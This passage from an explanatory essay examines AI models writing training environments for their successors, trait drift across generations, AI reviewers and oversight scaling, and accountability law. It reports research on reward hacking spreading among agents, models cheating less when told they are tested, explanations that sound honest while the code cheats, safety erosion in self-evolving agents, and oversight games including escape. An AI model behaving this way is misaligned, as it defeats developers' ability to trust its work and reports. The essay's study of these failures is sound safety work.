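The researchers also instructed judges to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, 6 of 12 combinations showed a reliable shift, but in two of these the student moved away from the judge's preference. The students' choices between answers about themselves shifted by about one percentage point at most. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model of either family. Those judges had preferences too, but their preferences raised the scores of different lists, which did not happen to move the student.

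Using an unrelated model as judge therefore looks like an easy precaution. For now the danger is mostly theoretical. The students had fewer than two billion parameters, the lists were meaningless, and the judge scored how probable a text was instead of following a rubric. A grader that runs tests on a bug fix probably leaves much less room for incidental preferences than a model that judges essays.

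A model could also express a trait in the environments it writes, through the situations it chooses or the tests it leaves out. Neither Cloud and colleagues nor Kim and Choi tested this, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers could take two copies of a model that differ in one trait, have each write a thousand environments, train identical students on the two sets and compare the students. Developers would learn more about AI-designed curricula from a clear result in either direction than from another experiment with number lists.

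### Repeating the loop

A trait that survives one step might fade or grow over ten. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of repeated self-improvement, including two in which a model produced its own curriculum.

One of these, Absolute Zero, has a single model take turns proposing coding tasks and solving them. The researchers ran it for 200 training steps on two Qwen models with seven billion parameters. Every ten steps they measured how often the model responded safely to a fixed set of harmful requests, and the rate fell as training went on. Shao and colleagues note that safety can decline even when the tasks a model writes contain nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero training.

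The other system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer. It finds where it recently failed and generates harder tasks around those failures, much like the fourth degree of delegation in the date-library example. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

These results don't show that it matters who wrote the tasks. Any long run of training on coding or computer use might weaken a model's refusals, and the researchers did not train a comparison model for as long on human-written tasks. *SEABench* (2026) similarly criticizes the study for comparing agents before and after self-improvement without tracing the failures to self-improvement rather than chance or other causes.

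Shao and colleagues also ran loops that did not change the model's parameters, so there was no successor in the strict sense. A coding agent that used lessons from three rounds of its own past work refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. In another test, a customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds of simulated conversations, then deteriorated abruptly by round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between those rounds and received a high rating, and after that single event it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) ran similar loops for up to 800 steps and also found that safety declined even when the experience was harmless. Including refusals in the experience helped, but the agents then refused too much.

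Vo and colleagues ran the clearest repeated experiment on inheritance. They taught a Qwen model to prefer owls, had it write number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy then wrote the lists for the next, and the process continued for ten generations. They did this three times, keeping the base model, the filter and the training settings fixed. When asked about animals, the first teacher always mentioned owls, the first student did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth did so 21.1% of the time. The original model never did in 300 attempts.

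After the large loss at the first step, the trait faded slowly, keeping about 90% of its strength from each generation to the next. This may overstate how well such traits last, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers based on how many usable number lists they produced.

In such experiments, every generation commonly starts from the same original model. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) explains that this separates the effects of the data from changes that build up in the parameters. But it also makes the experiments less like a developer's loop, where each round continues from the previous checkpoint.

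Accidental changes accumulate over generations even when nobody gives the first model a trait to pass on. *Break Step* (2026) trained eight models on their own output, with fresh random seeds for each generation. After three generations, the text of five models had drifted slowly, and a standard measure of its unpredictability had risen by between a third and about 100%. The other three models became incoherent. For one model, the researchers also continued from the previous generation's parameters instead of starting again, and the results after three generations were about the same. This experiment measured the quality of text, not values. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring values. It studied chains of models that learned from one another's political tweets, in some cases for 20 generations, and found that the share of politically neutral tweets rose. This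 kind of drift can therefore make a model blander as well as more extreme, though a developer might not want a blander model either.

### A simple model of drift

What a developer compares each new model with can matter more than how large each change is. The following equation is only an illustration, since nobody can reduce a model's values to one number. Let $d_k$ be how far generation *k* has moved from what people intended. Each new generation keeps a share *a* of that deviation and adds a new error *e*:

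$$d_{k+1} = a\,d_k + e$$

Suppose the first model is exactly as intended and every generation adds an error of 1. If the developer checks each model only against its predecessor, nothing removes the older errors, so *a* is 1 and the deviation after ten generations is 10, even though each check shows a change of only 1. If the developer instead pulls each model halfway back to a fixed standard, *a* is 0.5, and the deviation goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never reaches 2. In general, when *a* is below 1, the deviation levels off at *e*/(1 − *a*).

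| Share of old deviation kept (*a*) | Deviation after ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | Levels off at 10 |
| 1 | 10 | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 26 | Grows faster and faster |

The last row represents a chain in which deviation in one model leads to more deviation in its successor. This might happen if a model that had learned to cheat also wrote graders that were easier to cheat.

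In this model, accidental errors in random directions partly cancel, so with *a* at 1 the typical deviation after ten generations is about the square root of 10, or 3.2. An inherited bias pushes the same way every time and produces a deviation of 10. A trait that grows steadily from one generation to the next is therefore a reason to look for a common cause, such as a preference of the AI model that writes the tasks.

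*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns of the case in the third row, where every generation passes its own safety check but the total change across the chain exceeds an acceptable limit. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes comparing each model with the first one, so that small changes from cycle to cycle can't hide a long-term trend. The owl experiment resembles a chain with *a* at about 0.9 and no new error, because every generation started again from a model with no preference for owls.

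### Whether a fixed standard can be measured

To pull a model halfway back, a developer has to know how far it has moved and from what. The first model in the chain is a convenient reference because the developer can keep a copy of it. But its faults then become part of the standard, and every improvement counts as deviation. A written description of the intended behaviour avoids that problem, but someone has to turn it into tests, and any error in the tests shifts the whole chain. If the tests were off by 3 in the example above, the chain would settle at a deviation of 5 instead of 2.

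A measurement may also depend on conditions that nobody thought to vary. Vo and colleagues retested their tenth-generation models without the standard instruction used throughout training, and the models no longer mentioned owls. A measure of their internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers on every question, so the trait remained but didn't show in their answers. The researchers could find it only because they knew which trait to look for. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies for emergent misalignment can similarly hide it until a particular context brings it out.

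Average scores can also hide serious misconduct, as they did for the small Olmo model that often framed its colleague. A separate limit for each serious kind of misconduct would be safer than a single limit for the average.

Keeping a model close to its starting point also does not necessarily preserve its values. Many training runs include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When Golechha and colleagues used a strong penalty, models still learned to cheat, but more often wrote reasoning that made them appear to be solving the problem honestly. These runs produced less misconduct beyond the cheating itself, but people who relied on the written reasoning would have been less likely to notice the cheating.

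Even a good test needs repeating when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that decide whether an action is permitted. Some edits saved time by remembering an earlier permission instead of checking it again, which was safe until the researchers added a rule that let someone else revoke the permission. The models doing the editing stayed fixed, so the experiment concerns how people select improved versions, not how values change.

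In 22 of 48 runs, a system that ranked programs by their scores under an old rule kept choosing an unsafe one for up to 100 edits, even though a correct version was available every time. When the researchers retested the stored programs under the new rule, the system chose a correct one in all 48 runs, though between three and six of the chosen programs still failed a separate set of tests. In other runs, the system rejected every new proposal and left a failed program running by default. Switching to the original program solved this, and editing the original also tended to produce a good repair more often than editing the failed version.

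A developer could apply the same habits to models. It could keep the earliest trusted checkpoint, rerun the current tests on both old and new models, and decide in advance what to do if no model passes. The tests would cover only specific behaviours, such as cheating on unfamiliar tasks or deceiving a user, and the developer would have to keep them out of training. They would fall far short of measuring a model's values, but they would stop some kinds of drift from accumulating unnoticed.

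### Trusting a successor

An AI system that helps build its successor might itself check that the successor shares its goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an idealised version of this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. They wanted an agent that could approve a successor of the same design, which could then approve another, like tiles that continue a pattern.

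The difficulty is that the agent can't foresee everything its successor will do. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action to be good, the action really is good. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent has to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. For a system of axioms *T* that includes basic arithmetic, and any statement φ,

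$$\text{if } T \text{ proves “if } T \text{ proves } \varphi\text{, then } \varphi\text{”, then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

A system that could prove that everything it proves is true would be able to prove every statement, including false ones. An agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only approve one with even weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described several partial ways around this but regarded none as a full solution.

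Developers don't approve models by formal proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from gathering evidence that a model is usually reliable. The paper is more useful as a reminder of how much a general guarantee would have to cover. Even a perfect solution would only preserve the first agent's goals. In the drift equation, every new error would be zero, but an initial deviation would remain forever.

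In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI system would have the same reason to worry about a more capable successor that people have to worry about more capable AI, because a successor with different goals could harm it. If the system couldn't be sure of giving the successor its own goals, building one would put those goals at risk, so it might well refuse. Salib therefore finds reason for optimism in the difficulty of alignment, which on his view would restrain runaway self-improvement.

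The argument has several weak points. The reason for restraint disappears if the AI system learns how to align its successor with itself, which could happen while people still don't know how to align either of them. Competition could also override it, because an AI system that expects a rival or its own developer to build something more capable anyway may do better by taking part and influencing the result. The argument also assumes that the system has lasting goals it wants to protect, which today's models may not have.

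A more practical objection to Salib's argument concerns curricula. A model that writes 500 tasks about leap years never decides whether to create a successor. It supplies the tasks people ask for, and the developer decides what to train. The argument applies best to a system that controls the whole process, and much less to one that contributes pieces on request.

In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic writes that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. This corresponds to *a* above 1. Anthropic also writes that if models are well enough aligned and have good enough research judgment, they might find solutions to alignment that people have not, or be wise enough to halt development if they find none. That would reduce both the old deviation and the new errors.

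The evidence so far doesn't settle which is more likely. The trait faded in the owl experiment, while safety declined in the self-training experiments, and neither had a leading model design a full curriculum for the next generation. Good results in the first two or three generations would not settle it either, because a chain with *a* at 1.2 looks much like one with *a* at 0.9 over that span. Anthropic concedes that people may not manage to build and verify the tools they would need to tell which path they are on.

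## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

People can't read a curriculum of 10,000 environments in any reasonable time, but an AI system could. It could open every grader, try to earn the reward without doing the work, and report what it found. People would then spend their limited time checking the reviewer instead of the environments. This is the practical case for scalable oversight, which means using AI to help supervise work that people could not check unaided. This works only if people can find out how often the reviewer is wrong, and it works badly if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the environments.

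The idea goes back to 2018, when Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. In this method, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate a more capable system, which can then help them evaluate the next. In iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question among several copies of a model and combines their answers, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Both methods start from work that a person can judge and extend that judgment one step at a time. The arguments that judgment would stay reliable across these steps were mostly qualitative.

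### How success falls as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the idea by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's, then

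$$P(\text{overseer wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. The slope differs by game and between the two roles. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger system's answers about ten times in eleven.

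| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate result is worse than it looks. The success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

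These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. The chain helps a little when checking is much easier than evading the check, and otherwise does harm. Suppose that an overseer and opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. Now suppose that overseeing is so much easier that an overseer of equal general ability has a 400-point advantage in the game. Crossing the same gap then succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three.

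Engels and colleagues also consider a developer who has to repeat the whole exercise for each new generation. If each generation had a 10% chance of failure, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure would be just under half.

The percentages don't carry over to training environments. The games are simple, and the opponents in them are trying to win, whereas most known faults in environments are accidents that nobody is defending. Overseeing accidental faults should be easier. The comparison between games is more useful, because it suggests that a developer should choose forms of review that make the reviewer's job easier. For example, a reviewer who can run a grader on a wrong answer has a large advantage over one who has to judge an argument that the grader is sound.

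### Reviewing code

Code review is a job of this kind, and developers have used AI for it longer than for most other kinds of review. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai and found that reviewing every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been a real gain, though about two thirds would still have reached users.

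The retrospective covers the bugs the reviewer missed but not its false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a version of the tool for customers, reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That rate is low, but engineers may ignore findings they think are wrong instead of marking them. The reviewer produces findings in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines.

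A team can also pay for a more thorough review. A member of the team told O'Reilly, the technology publisher, that they plot the number of reviewing agents against the number of bugs found, and that they chose the heaviest version because the extra robustness was fairly cheap. A developer could make the same plot for environments by planting known flaws in a few hundred of them. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, so 10,000 reviews would take about 3,300 hours, but a company running 140 at a time would finish within a day.

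Environments are harder to review than ordinary code in that the reviewer must notice what is missing. A bug usually makes a program do something its author did not want, but a trip-planning grader that omits the rule against repeating restaurants still runs without errors. In OpenAI's comparison of agents and engineers, the agents did worst at noticing such omissions.

### Judging research proposals

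Reviewers have to judge some questions about a curriculum without a test they could run, such as which of two sets of tasks would produce a more honest model, or whether a new kind of environment is worth building. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in groups, with each group answering the same question. Four experienced researchers scored each group independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident in their preference after the discussion and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

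The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing could produce agreement of about 40% to 60%, so Fable 5 was at the edge of that range and almost all the other models were within it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 may do worse when both proposals answer the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 belong to the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is probably too few to be chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it. The same habit would be harmful in a reviewer of environments, because a batch of tasks may match its specification perfectly and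 still be bad to train on.

The comparison favours people because the benchmark includes only pairs on which at least one researcher had a firm opinion. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used very little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. The commenter doubted that either could form a considered opinion under those conditions. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked. *TastyBench*, an earlier benchmark, tried to avoid relying on opinions by testing whether models could predict which papers would gather citations fastest. Models did badly at that too, but its makers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a good project.

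### Why checks go better than judgment

Models do much better when their work can be checked against something other than opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks over many rounds. The agents were not allowed to train the target model to copy their own behaviour or that of any stronger model, so the gains had to come from the method. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

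The researchers consider this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This holds for scoring the fixes, but someone still has to make sure that the score measures honesty and not an imitation that is easier to produce, just as people had to write the rubric for Anthropic's project that recovered 97% of a performance gap.

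*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found a similar strength in research skill. A model receives a fixed research problem and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. On eight problems, the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than the best attempts by 24 human experts. It was 2.3 times as efficient (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it could match their scores with less than half the computing. *TasteVal* and *TASTE* (Baig and colleagues) both discuss research taste but measure different abilities. A model in *TasteVal* sees the result of each experiment and can change its mind before the next one, while a model in *TASTE* gives one opinion and never learns whether it was right.

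Feedback of that kind probably explains most of the difference. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempt, so models have also had far more practice at such problems. And a developer can measure how often a check fails by running it on known cases, whereas a judgment can only be compared with somebody else's judgment. The date-library task raises questions of both kinds:

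| Question for the reviewer | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Do the tests accept code that only writes in answers for the tested dates? | Running such code |
| Do the tests reject a correct repair written in an unusual way? | Running several correct repairs |
| Does the bug report mention everything that the tests require? | Comparing the two, with some room for argument |
| Would 500 tasks like this make a model careless about security? | Training a model on them and testing it |
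| Should the next model practise bug repair at all? | People's judgment |

An AI reviewer could take over the first two questions today, with people checking a sample of its work. It can help with the third. The fourth can be answered, but doing so takes a lot of resources. The last has the least evidence that AI help works. Developers can move some questions up the table by making them more specific. For example, they can replace "Is this grader any good?", which requires judgment, with "Can any of these twenty wrong solutions pass it?", which can be tested.

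### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer's average error rate can be badly misleading if the reviewer makes the same errors as the model whose work it reviews. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 environments are flawed and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws at random. It leaves 100 flawed environments, or 1% of the original collection. Now suppose that the reviewer is closely related to the model that wrote the environments, and that half of the flaws exist because neither model recognises them as flaws. The reviewer misses all 250 of those and 50 (20%) of the other 250, which leaves 300 flawed environments, or 3%.

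In general, if *p* is the share of flawed environments, *s* the share of flaws in the common blind spot and *m* the reviewer's miss rate on the rest, the share that remains is

$$p\,[\,s+(1-s)\,m\,]$$

More reviewers of the same kind reduce only the second part. Even if their other mistakes are independent, the blind spot stays where it was:

| Number of reviewers | No shared blind spot | Blind spot on half the flaws |
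|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 3% |
| Two | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Three | 0.04% | 2.5% |

A single unrelated reviewer would help much more. If it missed 20% of all flaws independently, it would cut the 3% to 0.6%.

A trial with planted flaws may not reveal the reviewer's blind spot. If people or an unrelated model invent the flaws, the reviewer in this example will miss 20% of them and seem fairly good, although it misses 60% of the flaws that the related model makes. People can find the blind spot by reviewing a random sample of the environments that the AI reviewer has passed. In a sample of 300, they would find about nine flawed environments, compared with about three if the reviewer missed only 20% of the related model's flaws. This takes 600 hours at two hours per environment, and it works only if people notice flaws that both models overlook.

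Some experimental evidence suggests that AI reviewers can inherit blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about the internal activity of another model. The researchers trained one oracle from a model with a fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but detect the other, and 20 more models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern. These fixations were artificial, and detecting one is a different task from reviewing a grader. But each fixation was detectable by an oracle that did not share it, so the two oracles serve as controls for each other.

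Models also tend to be lenient with their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. R&D World describes AI agents that wrote research papers and used several tools to review them. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, an agent's own review never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that human experts rejected outright. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Earlier experiments found that models also favour answers from other models in the same family, even after correction for the answers' actual quality.

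None of these results gives a value for *s* in environment review, and it could be far from one half. A developer could estimate *s* by reusing the design of the oracle experiment. People would collect flaws from environments written by two unrelated models, and each model would review both sets. The difference between how often a model catches flaws in its own environments and in the other model's, adjusted for the difficulty of the two sets, would show how much the choice of reviewer matters. Until then, it is sensible to use a reviewer from a different model family, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share some blind spots.

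People who check an AI reviewer can also make the mistake of overruling it when it is right. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, described there as very tentative, in which peralice looked over attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. At a skim, the grader seemed to have a bug because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the model's code, and the grader was right. Anthropic's reviewers made the same kind of mistake when they dismissed correct flags. A person who reads only a model's explanation of its work is less able to judge that work than a program that reads the work itself.

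### A rejected cheat can still spread

Even if a reviewer catches a bad piece of work, other agents may still see it in a pipeline where several agents build, inspect and repair environments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when they do, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, which Vaid counted as cheating.

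When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of one another's submissions, with code that passed the visible tests marked "accepted". Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and assigned the labels itself. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record (34%) went on to cheat. In another experiment, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record (6%) cheated.

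Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance of the cheat as a kind of permission and also learn the method from the record. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was an example of code that passed, however it was labelled. That would explain why a rejection reduces copying but doesn't undo the effect of seeing the cheat. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%.

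Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, and 82% cheated if the cheat was already labelled as accepted. In a setting with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation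 cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%.

The results suggest some easy precautions for developers. As Vaid recommends, the pipeline could run hidden tests before it labels anything as accepted. It could also start each new task with a fresh agent and remove rejected graders from whatever the writing agents can read, although Vaid has not tested whether removing them stops the spread. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show whether a successor trained on such a record would show the same behavior.

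A reviewer also needs a way to act on what it finds. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which agents in an automated research community reported a cheat to the others but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. If an AI reviewer can only write complaints, its value depends on whether someone with the power to halt the work reads them in time.

### Reading a model's internal activity

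All of these reviewers judge what a model writes. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers a check that relies less on the model's own account. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to particular ideas. Vaid did this with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, comparing its average activations with and without a statement that cheating on the tests was allowed. On a scale where 0 stood for working alone and 1 for explicit permission, a record with an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label itself registers as permission.

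A developer could use such readings during training. If attempts in one environment often showed the pattern associated with cheating, people could examine that environment first, even if its rewards and the model's written reasoning looked normal. Because the probe would work without any analysis of the grader, it might catch flaws that a code reviewer had missed, though it would miss cases where the model exploited a loophole without recognizing it as one.

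Anthropic already uses readings of internal states when it tests finished models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readings connect an internal state to the model's behaviour. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts scored 6 or more, which means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. In cheema's view, Anthropic published too little about how, and how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

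People will judge an AI reviewer by its performance in trials, so it matters how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. In peralice's test, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. The test used only a few environments, designed to elicit cheating, but if a reviewing model responded in the same way, a trial would understate its usual error rate. One remedy is to mix planted flaws into the reviewer's ordinary work without announcing them.

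Internal readings are not fully independent either. The more convenient tools, including the oracles that missed their own fixations, use a language model to translate activations into text. A developer would want to build the translator from a model that does not share the history of the one being examined, which may be difficult when each generation descends from the last. If the two models do share a history, a reading that finds no problem may mean only that both have the same blind spot, so internal readings can support the other checks but not replace them.

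## Who is answerable: laws, company rules and proposals

An AI reviewer can't pay compensation or lose its job, however reliable it becomes. Suppose one model wrote the tests for the date library, which cover only three dates, a second model approved them, and no person read them. From this task and others like it, a successor learns to write code that passes the visible tests and does little else. A hospital uses the successor to write its appointment software. The software passes the hospital's own tests, but on the next leap day it books patients for the wrong day. Even if an investigator traces the habit back to the training tests, it isn't obvious who should answer for it.

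### A responsibility gap and too many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described part of this difficulty in a 2004 article on machines that learn. People normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions, but the maker of a machine that keeps learning may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. Blaming the maker then seems unfair, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

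In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge officials by their own contributions, rather than blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. He did not accept ignorance of a mistake as an excuse from officials who should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely.

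Matthias's gap concerns things that a maker could not have known, so it does not cover the missing dates in the hospital case. Nobody knew the tests left them out, but any competent programmer could have found the omission in a few minutes, and the developer's ignorance came from a decision to save reviewers' time. The gap applies more convincingly to the link between the grader and the habit, because someone who had read the tests would still have struggled to predict that the shortcut would turn up in hospital software. In the experiments on cheating, two runs that differed only in their random seed produced quite different amounts of misconduct.

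Thompson's problem fits the case better. One engineer built the pipeline and another chose the reviewing model. A manager decided how many environments the company needed by the end of the month, and a research lead settled the mix. None of them wanted bad tests, and each could reasonably have thought the checking happened elsewhere. The reviewing model's approval adds to the confusion because it looks like approval from a colleague who took responsibility.

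### Whether delegating is enough to make someone responsible

A natural reply to both philosophers is that the developer chose to let models write and approve graders, so the developer is responsible for what they wrote. The law often makes employers pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A model isn't an employee, but the reasons for that rule apply fairly well here. The developer profits from the delegation and can do more than anyone else to make it safer.

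The reply works for ordinary faults. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments in spring 2026. A developer that knows of such figures and still trains on graders that no person has read can't claim to be surprised by a bad one. Under Thompson's standard, it need only have foreseen that some graders would be bad, not that this particular one would be.

It works less well for faults that nobody knew to look for. Suppose the reviewing model had passed on a preference through its scores in a way that no reader could detect. Before researchers published the first experiments on hidden traits in 2025, a careful developer would have had little reason to test for this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a similar objection to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it becomes less fair to blame the officer who sent a weapon as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

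However, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume either or both in some cases where technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. An injured patient could therefore win a case without anyone finding out about the three dates.

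"Whoever chose to delegate" can also be several people. An executive may have approved AI review in general, a research lead extended it from code to graders, and an engineer stopped sampling by hand when the queue grew too long. The problem of many hands then recurs among the people who delegated. A contractor who secretly uses a model delegates without the developer's knowledge. Accountability requires that someone bear the consequences and that someone be able to explain what happened. If the chief executive is always answerable, somebody bears the consequences, but that person can't explain why the tests covered only three dates. A developer can arrange for the explanation only in advance, by putting a named person in charge of each generator and giving that person enough time to understand it.

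### What the law reaches

Of the rules that apply in December 2026, the EU's AI Act regulates training most closely. Since August 2025, developers that newly release general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply since August 2026. Its template for the summary covers all stages of training, including those after pre-training, and has a section on synthetic data, where the developer states whether it trained on AI-generated data that it produced or had produced for it, and identifies the models that generated the data.

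In the hospital case, the summary might therefore disclose that one of the developer's own models generated training material. It probably wouldn't disclose that a model wrote the tests, because tests score attempts and it is debatable whether they count as training content. The summary is also much too general to reveal a gap in one set of tests.

The Commission can request slightly more detailed documentation, which the Act says must describe the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A regulator could reasonably read that phrase as covering rewards, but a developer might try to satisfy it with a line such as "passing software tests".

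The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it commit to assessing large-scale risks, including loss of control, reporting serious incidents and assigning responsibility for managing the risks at every level of the organisation. The last commitment is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, but it concerns risks from the model. A developer could therefore put someone in charge of loss-of-control risk and still have nobody in charge of its graders.

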